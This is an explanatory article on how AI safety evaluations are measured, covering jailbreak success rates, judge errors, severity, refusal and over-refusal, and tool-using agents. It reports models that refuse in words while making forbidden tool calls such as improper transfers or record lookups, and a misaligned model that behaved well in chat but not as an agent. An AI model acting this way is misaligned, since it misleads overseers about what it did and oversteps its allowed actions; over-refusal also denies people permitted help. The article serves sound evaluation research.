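A test estimates only the middle term. The estimate depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure, how many attempts go into each count and how well the judge applies the definition. Changing any of these can change the reported rate even if the assistant's behavior stays the same. Harm also depends on the other two terms, so it can change when the failure rate doesn't.

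### The event and the number of attempts

Suppose that 5 of the assistant's 25 transfer calls contain account numbers that the payment system would reject. On a test of 100 requests, an evaluator who counts every call reports a 25% failure rate, and one who counts only the calls that would go through reports 20%. Either definition is reasonable, but a company that switched from the first to the second between versions would report an improvement even if the assistant's behavior hadn't changed. The company could also halve the 25% rate by adding 100 harmless requests to the test, such as questions about office opening hours.

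The effect of repeating requests is harder to predict. Suppose the evaluator sends each of the 100 requests five times and counts a request as a failure if any response contains an improper call. If every request has a 25% chance of producing a call each time, the failure rate rises from 25% to 76%. If 25 of the requests always produce a call and the other 75 never do, it stays at 25%. The evaluator therefore can't calculate the five-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate without knowing how the risk is spread across requests.

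Published attack success rates mix these counts. Despite the name, they usually give the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of such rates meaningful:

- *Conceptual coherence*: the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, such as the chance that a single response is harmful.
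- *Measurement validity*: each rate measures its quantity accurately, which requires suitable test requests and a judge that applies the definition correctly.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an existing one on 31%. For the new method, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge. For the existing method, they generated one response. A request with only a 1% chance of drawing out a harmful response on each attempt has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The two figures therefore can't show whether the new method is better.

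To see how much repetition matters, researchers gave Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 160 requests from another study without using any attack. They sampled 50 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if the judge flagged any of them. The success rate was 83%, compared with the 31% that the original study reported from one response per request. The judge and the sampling settings also differed, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

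Many of those 160 requests were a poor test of safety. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers such questions gets a worse score without putting anyone in more danger.

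### Judges that disagree

Two judges can give opposite results even with the same requests and the same number of attempts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from its successor Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found that 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's were harmful, a difference that could easily be chance. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

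Two of the judges disagreed sharply about which model was worse. The table shows how many of each model's 520 responses each judge flagged, and how many of those the researcher had also labelled harmful. Some counts are calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

| Judge | Llama 2: flagged | Llama 2: also harmful by hand label | Llama 3: flagged | Llama 3: also harmful by hand label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
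| Hand labels | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier | 23 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18 | 7 | 40 | 6 |

The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look less than half as vulnerable as Llama 2, mainly because it missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses. Fourteen of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. Most of its false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, often of requests about bombs or other weapons, and it is given only the response, not the request. A reported rate can also be nearly right when most of the flagged responses are not harmful. OpenAI Moderation's rate for Llama 2, 3.5%, is close to the hand-labelled 4.2%, but only 7 of the 18 responses it flagged were among the 22 harmful ones.

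Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts every response without one as a successful attack, even an obvious joke. The researcher who labelled the responses counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do harm, but counted any attempt to supply the steps for weapons or hacking. Some of the disagreement also comes from where evaluators set the threshold. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted but 1.3% when only scores of 5 did.

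Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point rather than the truth because one person assigned them. But researchers often give readers no reference point for harm. Of 76 papers on adversarial testing that the team reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only 5 developed their own.

False alarms become more of a problem as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge had flagged 6,642 responses to attacks as harmful. People who checked them agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts and its description of the data point to 22%.) In one comparison, an attack method that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before the researchers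 allowed for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This result overstates how poorly judges perform in general, because one judge had already flagged every response in the selection as harmful. The data also can't show how many harmful responses that first judge missed, because nobody labelled the ones it passed. Agreement between judges was not much help either, since on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and still wrong.

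### Correcting for the judge

If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can correct the reported rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

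*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag. Lee and colleagues count correct answers rather than failures, but the formula is the same.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the judge misses more of model B's failures because they are subtler.

| Per 10,000 responses | Model A | Model B |
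|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 208 | 114 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 292 | 286 |
| Harmful responses missed | 52 | 341 |
| True rate | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Most flagged responses are false alarms for both models, because harmless responses are much more common. Model B looks safer only because the judge misses three quarters of its failures. Similarly, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama 3's 26.

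When failures are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on specificity. If model A's specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.97, its true rate would be 3.8%. At 0.96, it would be 1.3%. An evaluator would need to label about 1,100 harmless responses by hand to estimate specificity to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the error bars. If θ is the corrected rate and p is the observed rate across n test responses, then

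variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ harmless responses labelled by people, and q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ harmful ones. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 test responses from each model, plus hand labels for 500 harmless and 100 harmful ones. Model A's true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.6%, and model B's from 0% to about 11%. The correction has removed the evidence that B is safer, but it hasn't shown that A is.

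For model B, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and label responses by hand. The corrected estimate is unstable because the formula's denominator is only 0.22, and a denominator of zero would mean the judge was no better than guessing. Labelling 600 randomly chosen responses by hand would estimate a rate of 4.5% to within about 1.7 percentage points.

Measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them for every other reduces expensive labelling, but it can give misleading results. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. In the example, the error rates differ between models. Using model A's sensitivity for model B would give B a corrected rate of 1.3%, half of A's, when B's true rate is nearly twice A's.

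Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure with real models and exam questions. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge graded Qwen's answers far more accurately than Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The raw scores put Gemma only about 13 points behind, so the correction made the comparison worse.

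Measuring the judge separately on each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which takes the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on the test set and its average on the labelled responses. The worse the judge is, the less weight the adjustment gets. This put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points rather than 5.

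Fiedler recommends that evaluators report whether they corrected the scores and whether the models shared one set of error rates, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals. When those figures are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method with the most favourable estimate.

### How bad each failure is

A failure rate doesn't measure severity, even if the judge classifies every case correctly. If one version of the assistant makes 20 improper transfers of £11,000 each in a test, and a later version makes 5 of £400,000 each in the same test, the failure rate falls by three quarters but the money at risk rises from £220,000 to £2 million.

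Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks would miss this. They searched major machine-learning conferences and preprints for papers that introduced safety benchmarks, then recorded how each one defined risk, measured failure and handled uncertainty. After 160 benchmarks, new ones added nothing substantial to their list of patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary rates, in which every response either passes or fails. Only 36 graded severity. They coded the papers by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative.

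Some evaluators grade severity but then discard most of that information. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental-health counselling, a judge grades each conversation from 1 to 5, but the headline failure rate counts every grade of 2 or higher equally as a failure. The test also refines its approach up to five times and stops as soon as a conversation reaches 2. A model that would have gone on to do something much worse may therefore get the same grade as one that would not.

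A pass-or-fail measure can also miss failures that fall outside its definition. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of AI agents in which a defence reduced the binary attack success rate to zero, but one episode, 2% of the total, still reached the fourth level of severity on a graded scale of the agents' actions. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini, an older model, had a binary success rate of 48%, but 62% of episodes reached the fourth level or higher. These results come from one set of tasks and one family of attacks.

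Grading severity means deciding how much worse one level is than another. Averaging scores from 1 to 5 treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. For their mental-health benchmark, Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight the levels of a clinical scale from 0 to 3, and the resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. With those weights, ten cases at the lowest level of concern count as much as one at the highest. Other experts might choose different weights, but readers can at least see these and test whether different ones would change the result.

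### How often the situation arises

A 10% failure rate on a request that users make every minute is different from a 10% failure rate on one they make once a year. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this with a simple formula:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The formula multiplies a category's prevalence by the share of requests in that category that a model failed to refuse in the AIR 2024 benchmark. Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category, taken here from WildChat. The table applies the formula to two models from 2024.

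| Category | Queries per 10,000 | Claude 3 Opus: refused | Claude 3 Opus: answered per 10,000 queries | Llama 3 8B: refused | Llama 3 8B: answered per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 97.8% | 0.1 | 90.0% | 0.5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 14 | 91.0% | 1.3 | 82.2% | 2.5 |
| Violence and extremism | 79 | 82.8% | 13.6 | 79.3% | 16.4 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 68.8% | 185.0 | 80.2% | 117.4 |
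| Total | 691 | | 200.0 | | 136.8 |

This weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. The ranking can change when the categories are added up, although Yu and colleagues write that it is preserved. Claude 3 Opus refuses more often than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories and has the higher average refusal rate. Llama 3 8B still answers fewer requests in total, because it refuses more of the requests for sexual content, which are very common.

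That doesn't make Llama 3 8B the safer model, because severity matters here too. If answering a request for sexual content does less than about a fifteenth as much harm as answering one in the other categories, Claude 3 Opus is again the safer model.

The formula also treats every answer as a failure, even a supportive reply to someone who mentions self-harm. WildChat's users may not resemble a given product's users, and their requests may be milder than those in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues want only to show that even rough prevalence figures can change how a benchmark looks.

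A product's potential harm depends on how many people use it as well as what they ask. In the mental-health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 20 times as many such conversations with American teenagers each month. After weighting for severity and for how far each response fell short, they estimated its potential harm at about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. This total is more useful than the rate to a public health agency deciding which company to call first, though a parent choosing between the two products should look at the rate.

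They also tried to convert a failure rate into a dollar cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright tests under one kind of attack. For a platform that receives 3.65 million queries a year, they assumed that 1% of queries would be relevant attacks and that 0.2% of failures would lead to a lawsuit or payment. With a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they report as an order of magnitude, $10,000.

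That figure is probably too low on its own assumptions, because the $31,591 award it uses is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of very large awards. The awards in the data ranged from hundreds of dollars to millions. If they follow a log-normal distribution, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year. For harms with a few very costly cases, most of the expected loss can come from failures that a test may never produce.

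### Wrong answers and missing answers

So far, every response has either passed or failed. But a model can respond to a factual question in at least three ways. It can answer correctly, answer wrongly or *abstain* by saying that it doesn't know. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

A wrong answer is more dangerous than an admission of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of a computer scientist's dissertation. None gave the right title or year. A model that admitted it didn't know would have scored no better on accuracy, but it would not have misled anyone.

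Here are invented results for two chatbots that answer 1,000 questions about drug doses.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 610 |
| Wrong | 80 | 380 |
| Abstained | 320 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 61% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 8% | 38% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 12% | 38% |

Chatbot B ranks slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gives nearly five times as many wrong doses. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer measures harm more closely here, because each wrong dose could injure someone. The share of answers that are wrong is more useful to a nurse who already has an answer and needs to know how far to trust it.

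Some researchers change the definition of accuracy instead. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, and separately reports how often a model answered when it should have abstained. This definition works only if the test includes questions the model should answer. In one of the paper's tests, the model should have abstained on all 100 questions, so a system that never answered would have scored 100%.

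In another of its tests, with 50 questions, researchers told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when to abstain. Neither model then answered a question it should have declined, but both declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A patient who gets no answer from the drug-dose chatbot may call a pharmacist or may guess.

Even the count of wrong answers depends on how evaluators mark the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that when evaluators match answers against a list, the list may omit valid answers. If chatbot B words its answers in more varied ways than chatbot A, some of its 380 errors may be correct doses worded in ways the list didn't include.

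## Refusing in words and acting safely

A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose does harm through what it writes. A model with tools can also do harm through its actions, and its words may be a poor guide to them. Three quantities are easy to confuse with the refusal rate:

- *Harmful compliance* means giving the help that a harmful request asks for.
- *Harmful capability* is the harmful help a model could give if it tried, whether or not it normally would.
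- An *unsafe action* is a tool call that breaks a rule or would do harm if a system executed it.

Here are invented results for two office assistants. Each received 100 requests to get a payment past the second-signature rule. To measure capability, the developers also tested versions they had trained not to refuse.

| Per 100 requests | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in words | 95 | 40 |
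| Writes usable instructions | 3 | 5 |
| Makes an improper transfer call | 30 | 4 |
| Writes usable instructions when trained not to refuse | 90 | 10 |

Assistant A looks safer in its replies, but it makes far more improper transfers. Assistant B refuses fewer than half of the requests, but most of its answers are too confused to use. Assistant A would also be more useful to someone who stole the model and removed its safeguards.

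### Answers that are no use to anyone

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model that does not refuse may still give no useful help. Many researchers had counted a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training, as successful whenever the model did not explicitly refuse. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the model's full answers were generally empty or incoherent.

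Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores each response on what it offers the person asking:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the benchmark rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness therefore scores 0.375. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both.

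To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to 17 jailbreak methods. Counting the responses without refusal phrases tended to rank the methods in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues attribute the difference to the tendency of jailbreaks to make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

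The scoring prompt, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, includes an instruction to give the higher rating when in doubt. Even so, StrongREJECT's scores averaged only about 0.01 above the human ratings. A greater weakness is that a convincing answer with a serious factual error might still score well.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues recorded Gemma refusing to pull a patient's record while calling the records tool. They also measured how often refusals in chat carry over to actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts came in matched groups of three: a plain chat request with no tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that put more pressure on the model. Each model therefore received 384 harmful groups.

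Each of the four fields had five tools, such as one that sends a wire transfer and one that changes a student's grade. Gupta and colleagues wrote a rule for each of the 20 tools to flag forbidden calls, such as those with no approval ticket. Claude Opus 5 classified whether the written replies were refusals. Its labels matched those of another Anthropic model on 97.4% of 538 examples, though two models from the same company may make some of the same mistakes.

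Their primary metric, *conditioned divergence*, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat whose matched tool run contains a forbidden call / all requests refused in chat

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused about 292 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made a forbidden call on about 67 of those 292, so its conditioned divergence was 23%. The table gives the results for all five models under ordinary prompting with tools. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

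| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, all requests | Forbidden call, requests refused in chat | Forbidden call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 52%. The two simpler metrics can also rank models in opposite orders. Llama refused more often than Cohere's Command R but made forbidden calls more than twice as often, so a company choosing between them on refusal rates would pick Llama.

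Every model made forbidden calls less often on the requests it had refused in chat than on the others. A refusal therefore helps predict which requests a given model will handle safely, even though the refusal rate is a poor way to rank models. Medical statisticians draw the same distinction between a surrogate that works for individual patients and one that works across trials.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can't raise or lower its conditioned divergence just by refusing more or less often. But its refusals determine which requests are counted. Mistral's figure covers about 167 requests and Qwen's about 289. If Mistral refused only the most blatant requests, the two figures would come from tests of different difficulty.

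The tool prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts never mentioned any, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. Adding pressure to the prompt raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, made no difference in Llama or Command R, and slightly lowered it in Gemma.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's request, can matter more. With a neutral system prompt, Gemma's conditioned divergence was 25%, and explicit safety reminders cut it to 3%. Similar reminders cut Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A test result under one system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a product that uses another.

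### Models that seldom act

The count of forbidden calls is closer to harm than the refusal rate, but it can also mislead. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low rate of forbidden calls partly reflects how seldom it uses tools, and if a company needed the assistant to do more work, its forbidden calls might rise too.

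Gupta and colleagues strengthened a pattern in the models' internal activity that is associated with refusal. At one setting, Llama's forbidden calls on harmful requests fell from 52% to 2%, but its use of tools on harmless requests also fell, from 93% to 12%. When the altered model did call a tool on a harmful request, the call was forbidden 80% of the time, compared with 67% before, although it made very few such calls. The model had mostly stopped acting, so the drop in forbidden calls alone would make the alteration look more successful than it was.

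The starting figure of 52% is much higher than the 29% in the main results, and two other experiments in the paper start at 45% and 61%. Llama's true rate is therefore uncertain, but all these figures are well above Command R's.

A model that avoids using its tools can still write a harmful answer. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a relevant web page and a tool to fetch it. They scored the final answer whether or not the model had fetched the page.

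| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Harmful answer without fetching | Harmful answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

As a share of all harmful requests, Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of harmful answers after a tool call to fetch a page, but the third-highest total rate of the seven models, because it usually answered without calling the tool. An evaluator who scored only the answers that followed a tool call would have missed most of its harmful answers.

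Nawal and colleagues also tested whether training a model to refuse in writing makes it use tools more safely. They trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, page fetches on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched the page on at least 95% of harmless requests. Two others stopped using the tool even on harmless requests, and the remaining two also lost some of their ability to use it properly. The results suggest that the link between refusing and acting depends on the model, though the researchers trained each model only once. An evaluator therefore can't tell from safer replies alone whether a model will also act more safely.

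### Frontier models

The models in these two studies are fairly small or old. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six of the most capable models available in February 2026 in simulated jobs, such as managing patient data and payroll records, and analysed 17,420 runs. They scored the reply and the tool calls in the same run, whereas Gupta and colleagues compared a reply in one conversation with an action in another.

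Each model received three versions of the system prompt: a neutral one, one with a safety reminder and one that encouraged tool use. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each model made no forbidden tool call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
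| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Under the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. Claude, when given the safety reminder, made a forbidden call in 1% of the runs where it refused in words. Even with the reminder, all six models sometimes refused in writing while making a forbidden call, 219 times in total. Nawal and colleagues found the same behaviour in open-weight models, where a written refusal accompanied about a third of the page fetches on harmful requests.

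Claude's lead under the neutral prompt comes mostly from avoiding tools. It made no tool calls on 74% of the harmful requests, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls, depending on the model. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation. Encouraging it to use tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, but also raised its share of runs with no tool calls from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why the encouragement had this effect.

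Some of the refusals may have come after the model had already made a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that a model gave after it had finished using its tools, so a model could have looked up a patient's record and then decided not to share it. Withholding the record would limit the harm from the lookup, but refusing after a bank transfer would be too late. In some runs, the researchers blocked forbidden calls. The models kept attempting them at about the same rate, but under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply after a forbidden attempt fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. The count of attempts describes the model's own behavior, so a developer needs it when deciding how to retrain the model. Leaks also depend on the controls around the model, and a company deciding whether to launch a product needs to count those.

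Half of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts named a tool and half described only the goal. For five of the six models, this made no significant difference to how often they made forbidden calls, which reduces the doubt about wording in Gupta and colleagues' study.

Another reason for doubt is that the tools were mock-ups that returned sensitive data without the logins and permissions a real system would have. In four of the six fields, any use of a data tool on a harmful request counted as forbidden. The rules also flagged 3.8% of runs with legitimate requests, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Cartagena and Teixeira used only English requests and gave each model one request at a time, so the results may differ for long conversations in which a user keeps pressing until the model complies.

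### Asking a model what it would do

Setting up tools and writing rules for them takes work, so many evaluators ask models questions instead. A questionnaire-style test describes a situation and asks the model to judge an action or say what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, gives the model the role of a babysitter who can keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal.

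Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires lack construct validity as measures of how AI agents will behave. They compare these tests with personality questionnaires, which are useful only if people who describe themselves as outgoing also behave that way. A model's answers would show that an agent is safe only if they predicted what the model does inside a *scaffold*, the software that connects it to tools, memory and instructions, and if the model's behaviour generalised across the situations it will meet in use.

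Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold and describe four differences between answering and acting:

- *Inputs.* A questionnaire states the relevant facts and makes the moral issue obvious. An agent may have to notice a problem among hundreds of emails and files.
- *Options.* A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made choices. An agent builds its own plan from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
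- *Interaction.* A questionnaire usually takes one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts.
- *Processing.* A scaffold may prompt an agent to plan and give it a memory, which can change what it does.

The babysitter item differs from real work in all four respects. It also tests whether a model can recognise the acceptable answer, which a dangerous model might do well.

The most direct evidence cited compares how models behave in chat with how they behave as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training on human preferences to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of the other evidence is less relevant. For instance, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic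 puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds can make models more capable but not that they make models less safe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether questionnaires are valid. They don't object to using questionnaires for narrower purposes, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgements. Their argument also limits what we can learn from Gupta and colleagues, who used a very simple scaffold with no memory or planning. A company with a more elaborate scaffold would need to test the model inside that scaffold.

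### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal rate can also improve because a model refuses too much. The bank's assistant could refuse every improper transfer by refusing all transfers, including those with both signatures. Evaluators call refusing harmless requests *over-refusal*. OpenAI acknowledges in *From hard refusals to safe-completions* that a model can be safe if it refuses everything.

An evaluator who tests only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, and counting completed tool calls may not reveal it either. When Gupta and colleagues slightly strengthened the refusal signal in Command R, forbidden calls fell from 12% to 4% and tool use on harmless requests barely changed, from 42% to 40%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 18%.

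Adding harmless requests to the test helps, but many requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. A question about laboratory technique might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. If the evaluator labels the question harmless, a refusal counts as a mistake, but if the label is harmful, so does any answer, even one that gives only textbook background.

### Scoring the answer

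In 2025, OpenAI began training its models on the safety of their answers rather than on whether they refused the right requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain the change in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model had learned to refuse according to the user's apparent intent. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious one, though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

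In the new method, *safe completion*, a model can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal may be perfectly safe, but it earns little because it helps little. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative, so a refusal that points the user to a licensed professional could earn more. The formula does allow some trade-off, since a borderline answer with a safety score of 0.5 and full helpfulness earns as much as a fully safe answer that is half as helpful.

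Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completion, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe completion made the smaller model safer when the user's intent was unclear and made little difference otherwise, although the model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity.

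The models' unsafe responses also differed in severity, which a refusal rate would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. The scale ran from 1 to 4 and gave a bare refusal the lowest score, so a model that added safety advice to its refusals would score higher even if users ignored the advice. Yuan and colleagues also averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two models' averages cover different sets of responses.

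OpenAI trained and automatically graded the models against its own content policies, so the safety scores could have improved without the answers becoming less dangerous. Human reviewers were a more independent check because they did not see the policies. They rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. In the controlled pair, the model with safe completion was rated safe slightly more often, 90% compared with 87%, and more helpful in 53% of comparisons, compared with 30% for the other model. The reviewers judged only the text, and nobody observed what users did with it.

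*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive refusals, describes a growing body of research on the quality of safe answers. OpenAI has also kept to this approach in its later safety reports. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. It separately reports that Astra acts more safely on harmful requests in agentic settings. An update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

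OpenAI still uses refusal rates. On its tests of jailbreaks for prohibited cyberattack help, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is more informative here than for ambiguous questions, because the company has decided the model should not give this help. But it doesn't show whether the answers to the other 8.5% would help an attacker, or how many legitimate security researchers Astra turns away.

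## What a model knows and what it helps people do

Even a detailed and accurate answer helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it and couldn't have managed just as well with a search engine. Developers often test a model's dangerous knowledge with exam questions, such as how to fix a failed virology experiment. An evaluator can measure three different things:

- *The model's score* is how well the model answers the questions by itself.
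- *The assisted score* is how well a person answers the same questions with the model's help.
- *Practical success* is how often a person with the model's help completes the physical task that the questions are about.

A model can know things that a novice wouldn't think to ask about, and even a novice who has the right answer can ruin the experiment through poor technique.

Some people would succeed without a model, so an evaluator also needs a comparison. *Uplift* is the gain in what people achieve with an AI system over what they achieve with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled ones might choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift. When each person either succeeds or fails, researchers can express uplift in two ways:

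risk difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

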